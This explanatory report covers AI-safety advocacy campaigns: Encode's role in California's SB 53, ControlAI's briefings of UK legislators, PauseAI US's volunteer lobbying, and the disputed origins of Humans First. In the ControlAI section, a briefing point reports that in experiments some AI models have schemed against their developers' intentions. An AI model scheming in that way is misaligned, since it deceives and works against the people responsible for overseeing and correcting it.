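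Encode first had this role on SB 1047 in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener authored the bill, Christian was the point person in his office, and Calvin was working on it for the CAIS Action Fund. The bill passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's office said in a press release that Newsom then convened a working group, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose a more workable alternative.

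Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, whose sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53*, recorded no timely opposition to the early version. In July Wiener announced amendments based on the working group's report, and Encode (2025) welcomed them the same day.

Most of the resulting law's rules apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects some employees who report dangers.

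The sponsors gave up a good deal to get there. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that answered opponents' concerns after the committee first approved the bill:

| Subject | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
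| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Removed |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

By then, unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups wanted more amendments. Newsom signed it on September 29.

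The law's basic design came from the governor's working group, which had recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener made many of the decisions about what to concede, as Revanur acknowledged, and Christian did the staff work for him. Economic Security California Action was particularly interested in CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the law also provides for. In its statement on the signing, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), the group mentioned access to computing power before safety.

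Revanur gives Encode most of the credit for keeping the law's coverage of models that companies use internally. This coverage matters because companies may use their most capable systems well before the public can try them. She said that industry wanted to remove the provision and that Encode negotiated very hard to keep it. The claim about Encode's role rests on her account, but the committee's analysis confirms that the provision survived. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The sponsors kept this reporting requirement but lost public access to the summaries.

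Credit for the earlier campaign is also hard to divide. Revanur said Encode did much of the work of bringing unions and Hollywood actors behind SB 1047. Wiener credited Christian with organizing movie stars, Nobel laureates and technology companies, and Calvin led the collaboration for the CAIS Action Fund, according to his biography. These accounts may all be right, but Christian and Calvin now work for Encode, so a reader of its staff page could easily credit the group with work they did in other jobs.

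Encode more plausibly influenced the details of SB 53 than whether California passed such a law. Something like it might have passed without Encode, since the bill was much weaker than SB 1047 and legislators had become more worried about AI in the meantime. Revanur acknowledged both changes but replied that the campaign for SB 1047 had built the coalition, familiarized legislators with the issue and led Newsom to convene the working group. The last claim is well supported, since he convened the group after vetoing SB 1047. Still, Wiener introduced both bills and had a capable aide running them, so he would probably have tried again without Encode as a sponsor.

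The concession on audits may not have mattered much in the long run. Revanur argues that a first law makes other states more willing to act, and in 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the independent audits that California had dropped. Encode says it also helped pass the Illinois law.

### Did its donors take it over?

A student group concerned about racial bias adopted the cause of catastrophic risk, dropped most of its students, and took money from donors with the same priority. This history can be made to sound like a takeover, and some of Encode's own publicity encourages that suspicion. Revanur's current biography says she founded Encode when she realized that advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well". People worried about catastrophic risk often use that phrase, but it is an odd description of Encode's original campaign, which was about bail.

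Encode's home page names seven funders. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both give heavily to work on AI risk. The others include the Archewell Foundation, set up by Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. The Omidyar Network was an early backer, according to *Encode Justice*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, and Susan Crown Exchange's *Tech and Society* lists the group among other youth technology projects. Coefficient Giving isn't on Encode's list. However, the list gives only examples and no amounts, so OpenAI had a point when it complained that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed".

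The risk-focused donors look more important from the known amounts than from the home page. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a $250,000 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that the investor Jaan Tallinn give Encode $516,000. Together, these amounts would pay about four people at the salary in the federal affairs advertisement, and Encode had three full-time staff in 2025.

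The same round recommended $383,000 of Tallinn's money for the Secure AI Project and $772,000 for the CAIS Action Fund. Tallinn was therefore supporting two of SB 53's three sponsors and the former employer of both of Encode's lawyers. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies, but that rule, as worded, doesn't exclude investors in Anthropic such as Tallinn. There is no sign that Tallinn asked for anything in return, but the shared funding made SB 53's sponsors less independent of one another than they appear.

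The dates are evidence against a takeover. Encode Justice signed the letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, 15 months before the institute published its grant. Revanur says she changed her mind even earlier, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. She had an incentive to tell 80,000 Hours that her change of mind was sincere, since many of its listeners share her present views, but she also volunteered that she had been wrong and dismissive for years. Her account fits the public record, though any undisclosed earlier grants could cast doubt on it.

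Encode's staff have few documented EA ties beyond funding. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Revanur recommends asking people questions over lunch at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace popular with AI safety researchers. She clearly knows that community well, but that doesn't show she considers herself an effective altruist. For Calvin and McGrail, the only possible tie is their time at the CAIS Action Fund. Christian's published biographies show no EA connection before Encode.

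Encode also works on problems other than catastrophe. It campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made deepfake pornography a federal crime, and it works on children's use of AI companions. These causes also win allies for the fight over preemption, so a donor concerned only with catastrophe might be happy to pay for them. But *AI 2030* covered both deepfakes and lonely young people turning to chatbots before either of the two large grants on record.

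Revanur more likely changed her mind first and then found donors who agreed with her. Those donors may have more influence over what Encode does next, because it now needs money for salaries. Its first members were unpaid, but a federal affairs director alone will cost at least $175,000 a year.

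## ControlAI: briefing legislators without starting connections

ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that people could no longer control. The group is a good test of whether advocates need insiders. By its own account, it had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it began lobbying there in late 2024, and it did not hire former parliamentary staff to gain them, whereas Encode hired former legislative staff in California. By May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement.

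### Who runs it

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. ControlAI's page on its UK work lists outlets that have carried his commentary, including TIME and the BBC, but doesn't mention any earlier employer. In 2024 he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which argues that safety in any high-risk field of engineering depends on being able to predict and control what engineers build.

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser, leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians. She trained in economics and international affairs, has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, and has experience in policy consultancy, communications and research. Her biography at the end of *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* lists no job in Parliament. She writes that some colleagues who brief lawmakers came from technical research.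 ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament.

Neither biography mentions effective altruism. Miotti posts on LessWrong and García Martínez quotes an essay from it, which shows that both know the rationalist community but not that either is an effective altruist. The UK page doesn't name the group's donors, so it doesn't show whether ControlAI is tied to effective altruism through its funders.

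Others in AI safety have publicly disputed ControlAI's strategy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the spectre haunting the ai safety community* was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes. But they thought it was still unclear whether demanding an immediate international moratorium on superintelligence would achieve more than building support for the UK's AI Security Institute and better testing of models.

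### How the briefings work

ControlAI first approached parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI. That was slow, so it began emailing much more widely, and more people agreed to meet than García Martínez had expected, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She advises others to keep following up, because a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox that day, and says nobody got angry with her for doing so.

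The briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez found that if she simply said that AI might cause human extinction, she had to prove it, and she lacked the standing to do so. She therefore starts with the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, which includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ControlAI relies on the signatories' reputations in these meetings, where a former congressman like Brad Carson could rely on his own.

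She then explains why those people are worried. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so they don't fully understand how the systems work, and in experiments some models have schemed against their developers' intentions. Makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe, and she asks why AI companies shouldn't have to. She also brings press articles and a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before releasing them.

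At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to sign a public statement. Signatories repeat the experts' warning about extinction, add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security," and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Several MPs and aides who saw an early version of the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

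They were wrong, but the statement is easier to sign than it looks. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, and the government had already promised the regulation that signers request. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which is ControlAI's most radical demand. ControlAI raised that later, once supporters knew the subject better, and so avoided the reaction that Green-Lowe had met when he mentioned a pause to congressional aides.

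ControlAI then uses each signature to get others. García Martínez asks at the end of a meeting whether a colleague might be interested. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find because nobody wanted to go first. The next 30 or 40 came steadily as ControlAI held more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

ControlAI also wants supporters to speak publicly and then act in Parliament. One such public statement is LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), in which a supporter quotes ControlAI's text and mentions more than 100 others. The article suggests that the AI Security Institute could become a regulator, which is much milder than what ControlAI wants.

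### How many signed

| Date | Briefings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | About one in three of those met |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person | Over 100 in total |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 in total, and about 48.5% of those met who had not already signed |

A third of the people ControlAI met in the first phase, up to May 2025, had signed by then, and the share for the whole campaign was nearly half. Well over half of the people it met after May 2025 therefore probably signed, unless many from the first phase signed late.

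The totals also suggest that many people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. If each of about 160 meetings involved one new parliamentarian, a 48.5% signing rate would give fewer than 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began. By one estimate, only five to ten signatures came from the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's supporters among the public had sent to British politicians. The remaining signatures fit García Martínez's account of colleagues recruiting one another.

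Of the 125 legislators, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. The other 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who can speak out but cannot vote on a UK bill. ControlAI therefore had the support of about 46 MPs, or roughly 7% of the Commons.

### An assessment by allies

The most detailed evaluation of the campaign is a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest and most efficient at recruiting politicians.

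The assessment is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff helped found. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. The assessment discloses all this and invites criticism. Torchbearer Community is also a close partner of ControlAI, and its website lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers as their joint work.

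They estimate that ControlAI recruited 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each person working on Parliament. The three most useful comparisons are:

| Campaign | Goal | Politicians recruited | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 |
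| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

The other five are harder to compare. They include a pledge for local councillors on Palestinian rights, a door-knocking drive by Greenpeace, and a Conservative environmental caucus that asked members only to support broad principles.

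ControlAI's recruitment rate depends partly on the start date used. The assessment uses December 2024, but García Martínez writes that she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024, and did so systematically from November. Counting from September gives 75 recruits a year, a lower rate than that of the People's Pledge, which also recruited nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI.

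The finding on efficiency is less well supported. Zero Hour gained about 45 supporters a year with one or two people working on Parliament, or 22 to 45 per person, so it may have been more efficient than ControlAI. The assessment also describes the People's Pledge as having far more resources, yet lists only four to six staff. That campaign also had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, which a staff count doesn't include.

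lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective places to give for people worried about extinction. But they measured staff time and give no figure for what the campaign cost. A donor would need at least a budget, and some idea of how much a signature changes the chance of a law.

The strongest point in the comparison is that the other campaigns had well-connected founders, celebrity backers, an established organization or existing public support, while ControlAI began with none of these. The comparison was also harder for ControlAI because it used well-known, fairly successful campaigns. Although ControlAI recruited politicians more slowly, recruiting so many to a new cause is impressive.

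### What a signature is worth

Signatures have led to activity in Parliament, including two House of Lords debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the peer who opened the January 29 debate named ControlAI as part of a growing coalition and urged the government to take the lead.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with advice from ControlAI. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency and require a report on possible causes, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared.

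On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offenses, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI had found a sponsor among its own supporters, which CAIP apparently never managed for its model bill.

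The comparison makes ControlAI look somewhat better than it should, because Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban. The government refused. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on November 13.

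The letter suggests that the original signatures reflected some commitment. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, and four months later more than 70 parliamentarians signed the letter asking for a ban. Some of them may not have signed the first statement, but John McDonnell, a senior Labour MP, signed both.

ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, who were willing to meet it but had less power than ministers. The British government largely decides which bills become law, and ControlAI has had little contact with ministers. Public records from late 2024 through 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters and about one with ControlAI, although the group has also briefed the prime minister's office.

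Other campaigns have had mixed results. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it also had about 200,000 people writing letters and a coalition of over 100 organizations. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many parliamentary supporters as ControlAI but has been campaigning for its bill since 2020. Campaigns can also lose parliamentary supporters in an election. The Conservative environmental caucus fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024.

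ControlAI has more legislators on record about extinction than any other group described here, but it has not gotten a law passed. Encode, by contrast, settled for much less than a ban and helped pass SB 53.

### The message, Parliament or insiders?

García Martínez believes that honesty about extinction helped, and the 125 signatures show that the early advice against using the word was wrong. But ControlAI never tested a milder statement alongside this one, so nobody knows whether it would have attracted more people. The success rate also rose while the statement stayed the same, probably in part because of practice and the growing list of supporters. García Martínez also credits public anger about sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

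The British Parliament was unusually easy to approach. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so a parliamentarian who wants to understand AI may have to attend the meeting personally. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, 126 included at least one parliamentarian. Peers also don't face voters, so they risk less by signing something that sounds alarming.

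Insiders helped ControlAI, but mostly after it had persuaded them. Its supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP. A colleague's introduction is more useful than a cold email, as research on American lobbyists' connections would suggest. ControlAI got these introductions without paying a lobbyist, but it first had to recruit 40 or 50 supporters without much help.

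The best-known insider is Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, described her in July 2026 as leading the campaign through ControlAI, but did not give her post or start date. The group already had 125 signatures by early May, so unless she had started well before then, her work can't account for most of them. She may matter more in the next stage, since she knows both chambers and can speak in one of them.

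Berger also told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI industry and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Ministers may find that combination easier to accept than a ban alone. But it could make ControlAI's message less clear, because the investment might speed up the development that the group wants to limit.

### Trying it in Washington

ControlAI has since used its method in Canada and the United States, which allows a rough comparison between legislatures. In about nine months, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers. Over a similar period in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The American meetings were usually with an aide instead of the member.

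According to the summary Miotti posted on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), the Canadian meetings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where he testified. For the United States, the summary gives the number of offices briefed and lgonza adds the number of members, but neither gives the number of American signatories.

ControlAI's American total looks respectable beside CAIP's 406 meetings, given that ControlAI had a smaller team and less time. But CAIP's lobbyists got changes made to draft bills in Congress, and there is no record of ControlAI doing the same. It's unclear whether ControlAI's American staff were newcomers.

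Orpheus, who met congressional aides in 2023, was clearly a newcomer. The only earlier experience mentioned in Orpheus's dialogue with hath is student politics and writing for a political magazine at college. Orpheus prepared by reading books about Congress, practicing with people who worked in policy, and consulting 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional aide, and one prominent figure told Orpheus not to go.

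Orpheus had some advantages. The email named the Center for AI Safety, and the center's statement on extinction, which Orpheus had helped draft, came out during the trip and became part of the pitch. ControlAI later built its British briefings around the same statement. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, and aides introduced Orpheus to only two members of Congress.

Those meetings took place when AI was new to most offices, and Orpheus doubted that the offices' curiosity would last. ControlAI's results suggest that offices were still willing to meet AI safety advocates in 2025 and 2026. Together, the two cases are good evidence that newcomers can get meetings in Washington without having worked there, but weaker evidence that they can get a bill passed, since neither newcomer has done so.

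In the meetings, Orpheus mentioned loss of control only as one item in a list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. García Martínez's experience in Britain supports that judgment. But Orpheus also found that people in AI policy discouraged newcomers from speaking so directly. Orpheus thought that some Washington insiders really would lose influence by doing so, but ControlAI had no such influence when it started.

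As a British group, ControlAI faces another difficulty in Congress. In a later review of the dialogue, Orpheus warned that American officials think mainly about American interests, and that foreign organizations often make the mistake of arguing from what is best for humanity. ControlAI warns of a danger to everyone, although it also describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. Beall's testimony, by contrast, began with competition from China.

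## PauseAI US and Humans First: organizers from effective altruism and from party politics

PauseAI US and Humans First depend more on volunteers, protesters and neighbors of planned data centers than on their own staff's contacts. Organizers run both groups, but their backgrounds differ greatly. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, spent years organizing effective altruists. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, started in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later campaigned for Donald Trump.

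### Holly Elmore's route from effective altruism

Elmore organized for effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020. She did research in evolutionary biology and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, according to PauseAI US's November 2024 appeal for donations. Her tie to the movement, through participation and a past employer, is about as strong as Green-Lowe's. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she had heard about AI safety through the movement for ten years but had not worked on it.

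Elmore changed course in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. She thought the response showed that the public was receptive to a moratorium, and was exasperated that effective altruists still called the letter unrealistic. She left a full-time job and asked for money on the funding site Manifund to organize a popular movement. She argued that other groups were committed to different strategies and reluctant to ask ordinary people to do anything, and that some objected in principle to popular messages because they lacked nuance.

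PauseAI US, the charity she later founded, wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It is largely separate from the global organization PauseAI. In late 2024 it had three staff and expected to spend about $295,000 a year, mostly on salaries. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, had helped lead the University of Chicago's effective altruism group and worked on state environmental campaigns. Lee Green, who ran operations, had more than 20 years of consulting experience.

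Two of the three had organized effective altruists at a university, and PauseAI US works somewhat like a network of campus groups. The national office recruits and trains local leaders, who hold events, collect petition signatures and arrange meetings with legislators. A PauseAI guide for local organizers covers finding volunteers online and delegating tasks to them. This approach could have come from effective altruism or from climate campaigns, which also use local groups. De Simone had met with about 60 state legislative offices while working on climate campaigns.

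PauseAI US still recruits from the effective altruism movement. An effective altruism jobs board listed its *Local Group Leader* role, which is unpaid and takes 5 to 15 hours a week. The group also posted *PauseCon US*, an invitation to its lobbying conference, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Her quarrel with the movement over AI companies

Elmore's main complaint is that effective altruists have become too close to the companies they worry about. On Manifund, she wrote that several people had told her they were afraid to do things AI companies disliked, because the companies might stop cooperating with their organizations. She doubted that tests of AI models could be much good if the people designing the tests were trying not to annoy the developers.

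In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore also called effective altruism's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She conceded that people could in theory do useful technical research elsewhere, but thought that in practice the training led them to the leading AI companies. She argued that the movement's culture then changed because so many of its most talented members worked there.

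Elmore can be harsh about individuals. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher formerly at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout," according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the introduction to an interview with her.

PauseAI US does not work with AI companies and gives only cautious support to technical safety research. One commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of the conference, thought this was a serious mistake. The commenter argued that many developers see no danger in AI and will carry on, so if worried researchers withdraw, they slow progress only a little and leave nobody to make the systems safe. The participant replied that AI's abilities are so far ahead of safety research that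 even much more money probably wouldn't close the gap in time. They disagree mainly about whether an international pause is achievable, and the commenter has the better argument if it isn't.

Elmore's views may also affect fundraising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made several smaller grants to PauseAI US but gave it nothing in its main round, and PauseAI US then launched its 2024 appeal. One commenter gave $90,000. Other commenters blamed funders' investments in AI companies for the lack of funding, as others later did in CAIP's case, but the fund's earlier grants make that explanation less likely.

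### Volunteers as lobbyists

In April 2026 PauseAI US brought volunteers to Washington for PauseCon, four days of training, meetings and protest. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a sympathetic account by an attendee who had worked on a book about extinction from AI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but who came in a personal capacity. The attendee agreed with PauseAI US more than expected.

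The training emphasized nonviolence, obeying the law and speaking frankly. Volunteers were to ask for three things:

- **A treaty:** The United States and China would lead a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI.
- **A public statement:** The member of Congress would acknowledge the risk of extinction.
- **A bill:** The member would support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by a Republican and a Democratic senator, as a more moderate option.

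Volunteers also had separate requests for members of particular committees, such as asking those on the foreign affairs committees for a hearing on a treaty. Someone at PauseAI US clearly understood how Congress works, even if most of the volunteers did not.

Volunteers are limited in whom they can lobby because congressional offices want to hear from their own constituents. The author's meetings were all with Democrats' offices, which had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. CAIP's lobbyists could concentrate on the committees that mattered, but a volunteer from New Jersey is most useful in meetings with New Jersey's members. PauseAI US can only fix this by recruiting in more places. Volunteers came to PauseCon from Texas, Idaho and Alaska as well as New York and California.

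PauseAI US had about 30 local groups at the time and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year. By October, it claimed more than 50 groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. That is roughly half as many meetings as CAIP held, though PauseAI US's 2024 budget was less than a fifth of CAIP's. The "lawmakers" probably include aides, since *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes meetings mostly with aides and only a brief one with a representative.

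PauseAI US also reports more than 1,000 calls from constituents to their representatives, about 500 of them against federal preemption of state AI laws. Callers reported these afterwards through an online form, so the count may have missed some. In October the group had raised $6,375 of the $10,000 it was seeking for better software. Many larger groups also fought preemption, so the calls alone can't have made much difference.

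Encode's founder gave up on unpaid students because she found them hard to motivate, and she also complained that their work didn't lead to legislation. PauseAI US has kept its volunteers busier, perhaps because it gives them a single demand and a specific job, such as following up with one office for weeks. It has not yet shown that this work leads to legislation.

Protests are the other half of PauseAI US's work. It has demonstrated outside AI companies' offices and held a rally at the Capitol during PauseCon. The author thought the rally attracted little attention from outsiders but made participants feel part of a movement.

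The 2024 appeal argues that a radical demand makes moderate groups' proposals seem more reasonable. It might, but a demand to stop AI could also make legislators suspicious of everyone who raises the subject. At PauseCon, guest speaker Connor Leahy described a congressional aide who asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a pause by one country would be foolish and that he wanted an international deal, which apparently made the aide reconsider. A less practiced volunteer might not have answered as well.

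### How Humans First began

Humans First started with Joe Allen, a conservative writer, and a research nonprofit. Allen had covered AI for *War Room*, the podcast of former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. He objected mainly to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, and considered it a threat to society and to Christian belief. He did not expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he thought warnings about it could support a popular movement. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First," according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

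That year Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who ran CAIS. Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague at CAIS, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First. It launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan organization with separate left and right "coalitions".

Allen and his colleagues toured the country, and Spitfire News counted nine town halls in part of one month, including four in Florida in the first week. In March about 75 people met in a church hall in Manhattan, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Jeremy Ornstein, who had organized for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump, opened the meeting. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left coalition, and Kremer led the right. They wanted politicians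 to refuse money from AI companies and their investors.

About half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay attacking the group. NBC News reports that his post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk called the essay "troubling."

### Relaunch under Amy Kremer

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" campaigning for an "America First AI policy". Kremer, who became chair, told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the cross-party experiment had been a good idea in theory, but that left and right talked and worked too differently. Transformer reports that the attacks from conservatives also seem to have played a significant part in the change.

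That same month, Humans First signed a letter, published by The Tech Oversight Project (2026), urging Democratic members of Congress not to let "Trump cronies" write the rules for AI. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. McCoy helped set up the left coalition as a separate organization before leaving too.

Kremer organized early Tea Party protests and chaired a committee that ran national bus tours. She then founded several groups supporting Trump. One of them, Women for America First, held a bus tour that ended with the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. Kremer helped get the permit for the rally but took no part in the attack on the Capitol that followed.

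Most of the people Humans First hired after the relaunch had similar histories. Transformer names five:

| Name | Role at Humans First | Earlier political work |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy Latham | Texas state director | Signed alternate ballots declaring that Trump had won Georgia in 2020 |
| Chris Barron | Communications adviser | Spoke to the media for Trump's 2016 campaign |
| Ken Mayo | Coalitions contractor | Directed field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary |
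| Tom Gaitens | Adviser | Trump delegate |
| Sarah Makin | Adviser | Senior adviser to the president and vice president in Trump's first term |

None of these descriptions includes work on AI. Kremer said she had not known what effective altruism was until a few months earlier, and that some of her team probably still didn't.

The relaunched group soon organized a letter, signed in May by more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, that asked the president to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. Lobbyists had not produced such a letter. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned about help with bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. CAIP's model bill would have given the government much the same power to block a release.

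The letter went well beyond what most of the White House wanted. According to Axios, even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. The administration has since become more active, including by imposing export controls on models it considers dangerous. But it was already considering stronger rules when the letter appeared, so the signatories may have had little influence on the change.

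Humans First then turned to data centers. In June it was planning rallies in five states, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. By July 18 organizers expected protests in at least 125 places, with the most in Texas. Volcovici and Baertlein (2026), in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*, called the protests the first coordinated national effort of their kind.

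Humans First also announced a September bus tour against data centers. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, noted that the tour could cause trouble for Republican candidates because it would pass through states with close midterm races. One stop was Lincoln, Illinois (Raju 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). In October the group published an AI platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

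### The astroturf charge

An astroturf campaign looks like a spontaneous citizens' movement, but an organized interest created it or paid for it. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the Dossier essay that Sacks shared, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being such a campaign. He argued that effective altruists could not themselves sell AI regulation to conservatives because their donors and institutions were on the left, so they built a group that looked populist and recruited Allen to make it credible. In his view, the group's real purpose was to control what AI systems may say.

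Schachtel had good evidence about who founded Humans First. He named Zhang and Agarwal, described their jobs at CAIS and CAIS's grants from Coefficient Giving, and complained that the group's website didn't mention its founders. Ornstein confirmed to NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money to be repaid from donations.

Schachtel offers much less evidence about the group's purpose. He infers a plan to censor AI from what he says "safety" has meant elsewhere. The letter in May was about weapons, infrastructure and financial markets, not political speech. Allen held his views before he met anyone from CAIS, and he told NBC News that nobody had recruited him as a stooge. CAIS said publicly that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

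In reply, Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. She added that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years.

| Question | Documented | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who created Humans First? | Two CAIS employees incorporated it, and CAIS incubated it | How much influence CAIS has had since the relaunch |
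| Was it independent when Kremer joined? | People from CAIS asked for suggestions for a conservative leader, and Steinhauser recommended Kremer | Kremer says the group had already been spun out |
| Did it take Moskovitz's money? | Open Philanthropy had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and CAIS lent money to Humans First | Kremer denies taking any; the Washington Examiner says the early funding came from Open Philanthropy |
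| Who pays for it now? | Humans First had not repaid the loan by August 2026 | The size of the loan and the names of any other donors |
| Are the protesters real? | Transformer's reporter met more than 30 at one New Jersey protest | A Republican consultant claimed that the group's photos were AI-generated, apparently wrongly |

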